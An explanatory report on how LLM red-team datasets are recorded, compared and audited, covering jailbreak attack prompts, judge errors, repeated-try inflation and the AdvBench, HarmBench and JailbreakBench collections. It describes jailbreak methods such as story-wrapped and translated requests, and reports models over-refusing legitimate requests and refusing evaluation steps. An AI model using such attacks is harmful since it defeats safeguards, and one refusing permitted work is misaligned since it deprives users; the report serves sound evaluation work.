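# Documenting and auditing red-team datasets so that AI safety claims can be checked

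## What a red-team dataset records and how a safety claim rests on it

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how to make it behave harmfully. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Computer security later adopted it for simulated break-ins, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes in a study based on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-team datasets. Companies, governments and academics now red-team large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

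A red-team dataset records the prompts used in such attacks, the system's answers, the scores and the test conditions. Checking a safety claim requires all of these, although the term often refers to the prompts alone. Many of the attacks use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should make it refuse. The seed prompt is the plain harmful request, and the attack prompt is that request with a jailbreak applied. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produced an answer the judge counted as harmful.

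### From a percentage back to single records

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of what developers publish: a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. This test result becomes a safety claim when the developer uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

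If the developer sent 500 prompts, a 94% refusal rate means that a judge labelled 470 answers as refusals and 30 as something else. Each label depends on the answer and the scoring rule, and each answer depends on the prompt and the state of the model at the time. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that an outsider needs the prompt set, the judge's procedure, a version identifier and the rubric (the written scoring rules) to evaluate the claim. Developers typically withhold the prompts, omit the instructions to the raters and do not explain their choice of threshold.

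Even the name of a test can be misleading. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. Scores on his version and the original are results of two different tests, but a reader could learn this only from a version identifier for the dataset.

A refusal rate of 94% also does not mean that the attack success rate is 6%. The interviewees reported that some models open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. Other models respond to a question about bomb-making with wrong or fictional instructions, which is not a refusal but poses little danger. Counting the cases of each kind requires the individual answers.

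### One record, field by field

The invented record below comes from a test of a bakery's chatbot, which must keep its recipes secret. System instructions are the text that an operator places before every conversation. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Field | Invented entry | What nobody can check without it |
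|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | "What is the secret ingredient in the ginger cake?" | Whether the system ought to have refused, and whether the answer supplies what the request was after |
| Attack prompt | The same question inside a story about an apprentice baker | What the jailbreak added to the plain request |
| Full transcript | A refusal, then a follow-up question, then an answer naming cardamom | Whether the label fits the answer |
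| Author or generating program | Tester 07, using a rewording program, version 1.2 | Whether hundreds of records are variants of one person's idea |
| Date | 3 March 2026, 14:10 UTC | Which state of a hosted model gave the answer |
| Exact model identifier | finch-2, build of 11 February 2026 | Whether the claim names the model that the testers attacked |
| System instructions | "You work for a bakery. Never reveal a recipe." | Whether refusals came from the model's training or from this instruction |
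| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 400 tokens | How far chance shaped the answer, and whether a length limit cut it off |
| Tools | Search of the bakery's public menu | Whether the model had help in finding the answer |
| Active filters | Input filter off; output filter on, version 5 | Whether the model or a filter around it stopped an attack |
| Number of attempts | Third of ten separate conversations | How much effort a success took |
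| Judge and rubric version | Language model J, version 4; rubric 2 | Whether one rule decided every label |
| Label | Harmful | Whether the published total adds up |
| Later corrections | 9 March: reviewer 02 changed the label to "not harmful", because the cake contains no cardamom | Who changed results after seeing them, and why |

The model identifier has to be exact because many providers offer names that point to whichever version they currently serve. In July 2026, during data collection for *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to gemini-3.5-flash and "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A year later, the same two names may point to other models. The provider matters too, because different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide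 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies.

Instructions, tools and filters determine what the testers attacked. Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to state whether they tested the version they launched, a version with its refusals deliberately weakened, or the full product with its monitoring in place. A reader can learn little about the unfiltered model from a 94% refusal rate for the full product, and another company may well build on the model alone.

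The transcript is the largest field and the one most likely to be left out of a summary. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a test of hacking skill in which a model scored unexpectedly low. The transcripts showed that the model had often declined to continue, calling the steps "too dangerous". A search for common refusal phrases missed many of these cases because models word their refusals in different ways. Without the transcripts, the refusals would have been mistaken for a lack of skill. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 20 attacks against 11 models and found that a low attack success rate sometimes meant that the model had failed to carry out the disguised request, which is not evidence of better safeguards. Transcripts should also include what the tools returned. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by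 AI agents, researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", a strong hint that it was being tested.

Testers need to count attempts because attacks are unreliable. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues heard of techniques that worked in one round and failed in the next. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent tries. Readers can't tell from the label alone whether the testers stored only their best try or only their first.

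*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red-team studies seldom set out systematic criteria for success. Different judges, such as a keyword rule, a refusal classifier or a language model with written criteria, can produce different attack success rates from the same answers, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Hong and colleagues rescored identical answers after changing the description of the harmful behaviour given to the judge, and the measured rate changed. *JudgeArena* (2026), a program for running such judges, therefore stores a hash of the judge's instructions, which is a short code computed from the text. Any edit to the instructions changes the hash, so a reader can see that two runs used different instructions.

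Corrections are legitimate as long as the old value is kept. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets an auditor trace them. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* documentation, a reviewer who changes a score can attach a name and a reason, and the program keeps the earlier score in a history and recomputes the totals. In a set of 500 records, the correction about the cardamom would lower the attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points.

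Official guidance on this is new, and most of it concerns ordinary tests of ability. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network asks evaluators in its guide to keep the full logs of both model and judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings, and warns that the logs may otherwise become uninterpretable. The guide excludes red-team testing. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file format in which every record must include a model identifier, the input and the scoring result. Such a format would let an auditor process records from several developers with the same tools.

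### Three ways to check a result

Recomputing means recalculating the published figure from the stored records, without querying the model. It catches arithmetic errors and undeclared exclusions. If the records include the model's answers, a second judge can also check the labels. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of AI guardrails, rescored every stored answer with a stricter judge. For one model and attack, the attack success rates in the two conditions were 79% and 32% under the first judge, and 68% and 21% under the second. Both rates fell by 11 points, so the difference between conditions, on which the study's conclusion rested, did not change.

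Recomputing a result also requires the rules of the analysis. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits one of Sarkar's own evaluations, in which some prompts were measured in more than one round. Switching between two equally defensible rules for choosing a round changed the main result by 7.1 percentage points, and the original analysis included no record of which rule was used. Recomputing also cannot reveal records that were left out of the file, so a developer who ran the test five times and stored only the best run would pass the check.

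Rerunning the same prompts on the same system under the same conditions tests whether the stored answers are a fair sample of what the system does. Inspect can export the configuration of an old run in a form that starts a new one, but the new run rarely matches the old one exactly. Answers vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers group requests on their machines. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates a manifest, which lists versions, settings and scoring rules and is enough for an audit or a rerun, from a much larger replay bundle for attempts at exact repetition. Old records often have gaps. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), researchers repeated an archived run and could match its temperature and output length, but the archive didn't record how the software had formatted the prompts or decided where an answer ended, and it had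 no checksum to prove that the model files were the same.

Tests on a hosted model, which users reach over the internet and never possess, can be rerun only until the provider shuts the model down. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request then fails, and that users cannot keep an old copy as they could with ordinary software. Sarkar finished measuring on 11 June 2026. By 17 August the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models in the main results and ten of the fifteen that the study named. The study can still be checked because Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs, from which most of the analyses can be rerun offline.

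The outputs were not enough to save one of Sarkar's findings. An earlier version of the study reported that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the testing program logged any reply that took longer than 60 seconds as a connection failure. That may well explain the result, but the models were no longer available, so nobody could retest them with a longer limit. Sarkar withdrew the finding with its cause unresolved.

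A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) measured variation over time of 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5, but could not separate changes made by OpenAI from ordinary randomness. Hosted models used as judges can also be withdrawn. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce one mental-health benchmark because its original judges were no longer available, and newer judges gave the same answers different scores. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) notes that even a medical paper that reports the exact version, access date and prompts may describe a model that no reader can query. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep their files.

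Repeating the test with new prompts instead checks whether the result holds beyond the prompts in the file. Readers will take the 94% claim about "harmful prompts" to cover requests that nobody has written yet. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, and estimates that it would score between 74% and 89% on other sets of similar questions. That range assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, but attackers look for requests that do not. For this check, an auditor needs a working model and a good account of how the testers chose and wrote the original attack prompts, but not the prompts themselves.

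### Evidence that is also a set of attacks

The fields that matter most to an auditor are also the most useful to an attacker. An attacker can reuse a prompt whose transcript shows that it worked, and can learn from the number of attempts how long to persist. Dates, rubrics and temperature settings reveal little by comparison. ISED warns that full publication of jailbreak tests would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Publication can also spoil the test, since developers may train later models on the published prompts, deliberately or by accident.

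ISED's answer is to send the sensitive results to the developer or to government institutes, and to give the public a general description of the dataset with some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples. An outsider can use this description to judge whether the test was well designed, but cannot relabel the answers or rerun the attacks. Once the provider has retired the model, outsiders cannot test it with new prompts either, and only those who hold the withheld transcripts can still check the 94%.

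## Public attack collections: how they were made and what their documentation leaves out

Anyone can download the four collections described here and read every prompt. They came out between 2022 and 2024, and researchers still take prompts from them for new tests. The oldest, from Anthropic, contains whole conversations with an AI assistant. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of seed prompts, so a user has to add the jailbreak, the model and the judge. JailbreakBench contains seed prompts and a separate store of attack prompts with the answers they produced.

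### Anthropic's conversations (2022)

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its early chatbots between November 2021 and June 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 conversations with 12 versions of the assistant, which covered three model sizes with four levels of safety treatment each. The workers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to get a harmful answer.

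Each worker rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left the definition of "harmful" to the workers. Three reviewers later rated 1,000 of the conversations, and their ratings agreed only weakly with each other and with those of the original workers. Fleiss's kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Two people counting the successful attacks in this dataset may therefore get different totals.

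A program also gave each conversation a harmlessness score. Anthropic did not release the program, so outsiders cannot recompute the scores. The scores are also a poor check on the human ratings, because Anthropic trained the program on the workers' choices in attacks on one of the 12 versions. Those attacks account for 17,739 conversations, nearly half of the file.

The collection is less varied than one might expect from its size. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template, asking for insults about one group after another, because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code. Anthropic's own staff had found that role-play could get harmful answers from the model, but the researchers say that the released data do not contain the successful attack types from this internal testing.

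Anthropic hosts the dataset but does not maintain it, has published no list of errors and plans no updates. Because the file does not change, it is easy to identify, but its errors stay in it. The dataset was still in use two years later. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) examined 29 leading models in July 2024 for *SafetyPrompts* and found that three had release documents with results on it.

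### AdvBench (2023)

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built AdvBench to test their own automatic jailbreak. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a US non-profit), Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. They wrote 50 harmful instructions and 100 harmful sentences by hand, then showed five examples at a time to a chatbot without safety training and asked it for ten more. The final set has 500 instructions, called "harmful behaviors", and 500 sentences, called "harmful strings". Later studies mostly reuse the instructions.

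Zou and colleagues describe the collection in a few paragraphs and a short appendix, and do not define harm. They wrote that they did not want to open a debate about what a model should be allowed to produce, and relied on the fact that most models at the time refused requests like those in the collection. They expected that the benchmark might need adjusting as developers changed what they prohibited.

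Many of the items resemble each other because a chatbot wrote them from a small stock of examples. The 15 sample instructions in the appendix include one request for how to steal someone's identity and another for a tutorial on identity theft. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had noticed that many prompts in the full set differ only superficially. This repetition distorts the attack success rate, since a jailbreak that works on one wording will probably work on similar ones and be counted several times.

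### HarmBench (2024)

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to replace improvised test sets with a common one, after finding at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, three US universities and Microsoft. They used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote 510 behaviours by hand, guided by the summary. *HarmBench* therefore states where its idea of harm came from, but the main text does not date the four policies, which companies revise.

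Each HarmBench behaviour has a topic label, such as cybercrime or harassment, and a type. There are 200 standard requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with background text and 110 that come with an image. The team removed requests that many people would make for good reasons. To check whether a search engine could do the same job as the model, one team member searched for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and 20 HarmBench requests with background text. The search answered half of the AdvBench requests and none of the HarmBench ones. A successful attack on an AdvBench-style request may therefore give the attacker nothing they couldn't have found by searching.

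HarmBench also has written criteria for success. An answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave are wrong. Mazeika and colleagues released their judge, a small open-weight model, so that later tests would not depend on a closed model.

The HarmBench team posted its attack prompts in an online archive on 26 February 2024, a few weeks after the HarmBench paper came out. The first version of the JailbreakBench paper later stated that HarmBench included no stored attack prompts, and the JailbreakBench team had to add a correction. A version number on the HarmBench release would have shown both teams which version the statement described.

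HarmBench remains a standard reference. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends it for its clear categories and reproducible scoring, and says its judge matches human labels about as well as GPT-4 does. But in *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that the HarmBench judge agreed with human experts on 78.3% of 300 examples, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4. Many of the examples were harmless, and the HarmBench judge wrongly marked 26.8% of the harmless answers as harmful.

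### JailbreakBench (2024)

JailbreakBench comes from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI. It has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. The harmless requests help identify models that refuse too much. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, refused more than 60% of them.

Every row has a field for its source. Eighteen behaviours come from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or an earlier competition by some of the same people, and 55 are new. Few datasets record this much about where their items came from, but the field gives only the immediate source. A reader who traces an item to AdvBench learns that a chatbot wrote it, but not when, or which five examples the chatbot was given.

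The store of attacks comes close to the full record described in the previous section. For each attack, it holds the prompt, the model's answer, the judge's label, the number of queries and the attack program's settings. Chao and colleagues also stored hand-written jailbreaks from a website that had gone offline. They name the tested models by dated versions where these exist, such as GPT-4-0125-Preview.

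JailbreakBench describes its collection as evolving, with planned updates to the behaviours, the judge and the results on closed models. The command printed in the paper for loading a stored attack specifies the attack method and the model, but has no argument for the record's version. If a later paper says only "we used JailbreakBench", readers therefore can't tell which behaviours or which judge it used. Within two months of the first release, Google's Gemini 1.5 team and several academic groups had used parts of the collection.

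### What the stated sizes refer to

Papers often identify the dataset they used only by its size. The published figures for these four collections show that size identifies them poorly.

| Collection | Stated size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2022 | 38,961 | Conversations |
| Anthropic 2022 | About 38,000 "comparisons" | Apparently the same conversations; a comparison is a choice between two answers, and one conversation can produce several |
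| AdvBench | 500 | Either the instructions or the sentences |
| AdvBench | 520 | The instructions, according to other sources |
| AdvBench | 388 | Instructions that Zou and colleagues used to test attacks on commercial models |
| AdvBench | 100 | The first 100 items of either half, used for attacks on single items |
| HarmBench | 510 | All behaviours |
| HarmBench | 400 | Behaviours without images |
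| HarmBench | 410 | The official test portion, after setting aside 100 behaviours for development |
| HarmBench | About 2,400 "test cases" | Unexplained; Mazeika and colleagues use "test case" for an attack prompt, so the number depends on the attacks |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Harmful behaviours |
| JailbreakBench | 200 | Harmful and harmless behaviours together |
| JailbreakBench | 300 | Labelled examples for comparing judges |

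The "comparisons" and the 2,400 "test cases" come from an overview table by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, which also describes AdvBench as 500 "strings", only one half of the dataset. If specialists who study these datasets publish figures that the original papers do not support, other readers are unlikely to get them right. The 20 extra AdvBench instructions could be additions, or the 500 could be a rounded number. Zou and colleagues did not give the collection a version identifier that would show which is true.

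Readers can also mistake one subset for another when both are the same size. The practitioner who deleted the 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench would have 410 behaviours left if he started from the full set, and the official test portion also has 410. The two sets differ because the test portion was not made by removing copyright prompts, but a paper could truthfully describe either as "410 behaviours from HarmBench".

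### What a datasheet asks

A datasheet is a fixed questionnaire in which the makers of a dataset explain why and how they made it, what it contains, how they labelled it, what it is for and who maintains it. Ganguli and colleagues published a completed one with their conversations. It is useful because they disclosed the template attacks when answering the question about errors and redundancies, and their answers about maintenance make clear that nobody will correct the file.

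The datasheet questionnaire suits collections of photographs or documents, which exist independently of any test. An attack record is the result of an experiment on a particular system, but the questionnaire has no questions about that system's exact version, instructions, sampling settings or filters. It also has no questions about how many attempts a success took, how the makers defined success or which known attacks they left out.

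Anthropic, for example, answered "No" in its datasheet when asked whether any information is missing from individual records. The listed fields include the size and type of the model, but no date, sampling settings or rejected answers. The answer was correct for the fields Anthropic had chosen, and the form did not prompt it to consider others. Anthropic also answered "No" when asked whether anyone had already used the dataset, although the paper describes how Anthropic trained its scoring program on choices made in the same attacks. It answered "Yes" when asked whether the dataset has a digital object identifier, a permanent reference number for publications, but gave only a web address on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

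The licence is also hard to find. The datasheet states that no third party restricts the data, but it does not name Anthropic's own terms. The main texts of the AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench papers name no licence either, so users have to look in the repositories.

### How practitioners make, reuse and check datasets

Documents of this kind record what their makers chose to write down. To learn about the decisions behind the datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched two sites where researchers share datasets and papers, found 107 suitable people, invited 76 and interviewed 22 for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. To limit idealised accounts, the interviewers read each person's published work beforehand and asked about specific choices in it. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three of the invited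 industry practitioners took part, so the study mainly provides evidence about academic research and little evidence about testing inside companies.

People reused datasets because few others existed when they started, or because they wanted results comparable with those of earlier papers that had used the same ones. They also adopted the datasets' definitions of harm, which they rarely questioned. Two participants sampled from AdvBench, whose makers had avoided defining harm. One of these participants chose mostly requests about illegal activities because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. A third participant filtered real conversations with a moderation program from OpenAI and then with one from Meta, so what entered the dataset depended on both companies' thresholds.

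People who built datasets from scratch made choices that the finished file does not show. One participant's team built a set of prompts about social stigmas. They collected candidates from papers and by asking people, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A user who sees only the prompts cannot tell whether the team rejected a missing topic or nobody thought of it.

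Eight of the 22 participants had people inspect at least some of the results, and most of the 22 had no particular criteria for choosing those people. Several relied on students or colleagues. One pointed out that judging an answer about poison gas takes a professional, yet none of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One participant scored answers with three automatic judges, hoping their errors would offset each other, but admitted that one judge could give the same prompt different scores at different times. If the documentation leaves out who the raters were and how they were chosen, a reader cannot tell whether a label came from an expert or a student.

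### How common the gaps are

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open text datasets on language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024, and recorded 23 pieces of information about each. They began with a public list, asked other researchers for additions and then followed the references in every paper.

Most of the datasets from 2024 (34 of 59) took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Röttger and colleagues see this reuse as a sign that the field is maturing. But a flaw in an old collection can also persist in several datasets with new names, and results on two datasets may be less independent than they look. Language models wrote all of the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, as they did for AdvBench.

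Fifteen of the 144 datasets still had no stated licence in December 2024, after the reviewers had written to the makers of every unlicensed dataset and persuaded at least five to add one. Half of the 144 were available only on GitHub. GitHub stores a history of changes, so a paper can cite the exact version of a file, but the owner can delete the whole project.

Because the datasets serve different purposes, the reviewers chose not to judge their quality, but they called for shared quality standards. They also found that developers made limited use of public datasets when releasing new models. Of the 29 leading models they examined, 16 came with any measured safety results, and for 11 of those the developer had used private test data. Only 14 public datasets were used across all the releases. These figures date from July 2024 and may not describe current practice.

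A project called *Improving Digital Safety Evaluation Datasets* plans to carry out the audit that the review left out. Its organisers want to examine widely used datasets for their labelling policies (the rules raters use to decide what counts as harmful), the origin of their content, their label definitions and their known limitations. They argue that nobody can contest a label without the policy, and put the point as "The policy is the dataset." They also intend to build a new dataset and publish it with its policy. The project is in its first year and has not yet published any results.

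### The case for openness

The makers of these collections defend publishing them mainly by arguing that it lets others check and build on their work. Chao and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies cannot be reproduced because the researchers withhold the attack prompts or the code, or test commercial models that keep changing. Ganguli and colleagues add that few others could afford to collect such data, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000 and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. They decided to publish after weighing the risk that someone would use the conversations to train a harmful model. In its undated statement *Red teaming and model evaluations*, Anthropic reports that one such dataset has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, which shows demand but not how many users checked anything.

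Repeated tests of one automatic jailbreak are better evidence that openness helps. Zou and colleagues, who created it, reported that it succeeded on 56% of single AdvBench requests against the smallest chat version of Llama 2. With the published code, Mazeika and colleagues measured 31.8% for the same attack and model on HarmBench, and Chao and colleagues measured 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Because the requests, the judge and the attack are all public, an outsider can test that explanation by changing one of them at a time.

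Public files also let users find errors. The practitioner who disagreed with HarmBench's copyright labels could correct them, but only for his own study. Anthropic's collection has no procedure for accepting corrections, and AdvBench's paper describes none. JailbreakBench invites new attacks, defences and models through its public repository, and its maintainers reserve the right to inspect submissions by hand and flag those with many false successes. Corrections to the other collections tend to end up in private copies or in datasets with new names, while the uncorrected originals stay in circulation.

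## When two attack success rates can be compared

Published success rates for the AdvBench team's jailbreak against one Llama 2 model, measured with different requests and judges, range from 3% to 56%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research ask when such figures justify concluding that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger.

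Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a medical example. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the people in the trial. They support the claim that the drug is better for future patients only if both estimate the same quantity. Two-year survival on one drug should not be compared with three-year survival on another, but the researchers find comparisons of this kind in well-known jailbreak studies.

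An attack success rate is an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack gets a harmful answer from a system. To define that probability, a tester has to say what counts as harmful, what population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and may do. Two rates can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and if each estimate is accurate (measurement validity).

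Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the same procedure produced them. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in both versions. Different procedures can also give comparable results. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French prompts, but the two results are comparable if both use the same definition of toxic speech.

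### How many tries count as one result

An attack success rate is usually a share of requests rather than of tries, and many studies count a request as a success if any of several tries worked. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working on each try. With one try per request, the expected rate is 2%. With 50 tries per request, it is 1 − (0.98)^50, or about 64%, for the same attack on the same model. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that every request is equally hard. In practice, some requests never succeed, however many times they are tried.

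Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings that control how a model generates text. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for the AdvBench team's jailbreak. But the new attack generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the older attack generated only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time.

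To find out how much the settings mattered, the Microsoft researchers drew 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success on each answer, and 49 attempts made at least one success much more likely.

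The same problem affects claims that a jailbreak works better than simply asking. One large comparison gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, 83% produced at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%, though the judges were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives similar evidence at an ordinary temperature. None of 50 plain requests succeeded against Llama 2 in one try, but after 100 tries a judge with written criteria counted half of them as successes.

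Testing several attack settings also gives an attack more tries at each request. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine settings of an attack in which one model rewrites prompts for another. Against one open-weight model, the best setting succeeded on 69% of 100 HarmBench requests, and the average across settings was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one setting succeeded. A paper could report any of these figures as the attack's success rate.

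A red-team dataset needs a row for every attempt, including failures, with the settings used. It also needs the rules for when testers stopped and how attempts were combined into one result. A label such as "Top-1" can't replace these details, because in one paper it means that at least one of several attacks worked on a request, while in another it means the score of the single best attack.

### Which requests and answers count as harmful

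The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without a jailbreak, which could mean that the models were unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy allowed. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow the policy.

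For each request, the dataset should record which rule a helpful answer would break, which policy version contains that rule, and how the testers chose the request. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a higher attack success rate for adult content than for crime reflects a weakness in the model or an easier set of requests.

A high refusal rate can be misleading because the model may also be refusing legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested current models on biological research prompts and scored how well their refusals separated dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but scored close to zero. Grok 4.20 scored better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

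Even with well-chosen requests, the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that 2% of a system's answers are truly harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The reported rate will be

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%.

The reported rate is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes are harmless answers that were misjudged. An error rate of 5% on harmless answers is not especially high, since the HarmBench judge's was more than five times that in JailbreakBench's comparison.

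If the judge made the same errors on every system, the reported rates would at least put the systems in the right order. But suppose a second system also has a true rate of 2%, and its harmless answers are worded so that the judge flags only 1% of them. Its reported rate would be 2.8%, making it look much safer than the first. Judges' errors do vary by system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that error with other models. In the same study, an attack's measured success rate was higher on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku with a rule-based judge (40% vs. 24%), but lower with a ChatGPT judge (36% vs. 64%).

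A judge's errors can also favour one attack over another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to the judge with written criteria. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

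The judge's false alarms inflate the success rate more when an attack gets repeated tries at each request, because a single false alarm is enough to count as a success. If an attack never works but the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the attack would still appear to succeed on about 92% of requests after 50 tries each (1 − 0.95^50), provided the judge's errors are independent.

A reader who knows the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate can correct a single-try result by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) gives the true rate of 2%. But when harm is rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%. The dataset should therefore include the human labels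 used to check the judge, broken down by system and by attack, so that readers can see how uncertain the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are.

### What a clean result proves

Developers often want to report that testers found no harmful answers at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly such a result supports a safety claim. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers at a rate p_u. Under the other, the model is acceptable and gives them at a lower rate, p_s. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

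[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

The numerator raised to the power n is the probability that the unsafe model would pass the whole test, and the denominator raised to the power n is the same probability for the acceptable model. A ratio of 1 means both models were equally likely to pass, so a pass is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a pass favours the acceptable model.

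With 520 prompts, a p_u of 0.1% and a p_s of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of about 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%.

A related measure is false certification, the chance that an unsafe model passes a test by giving no harmful answers. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts bring this chance below 5%. With a harm rate of 0.1%, an unsafe model would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. The table gives the number of prompts needed to meet three standards of evidence when the acceptable model's harm rate is half the unsafe model's.

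| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Prompts for a ratio of 0.5 | Prompts for false certification below 5% | Prompts for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds, only a ratio of 0.01 or lower justifies release.

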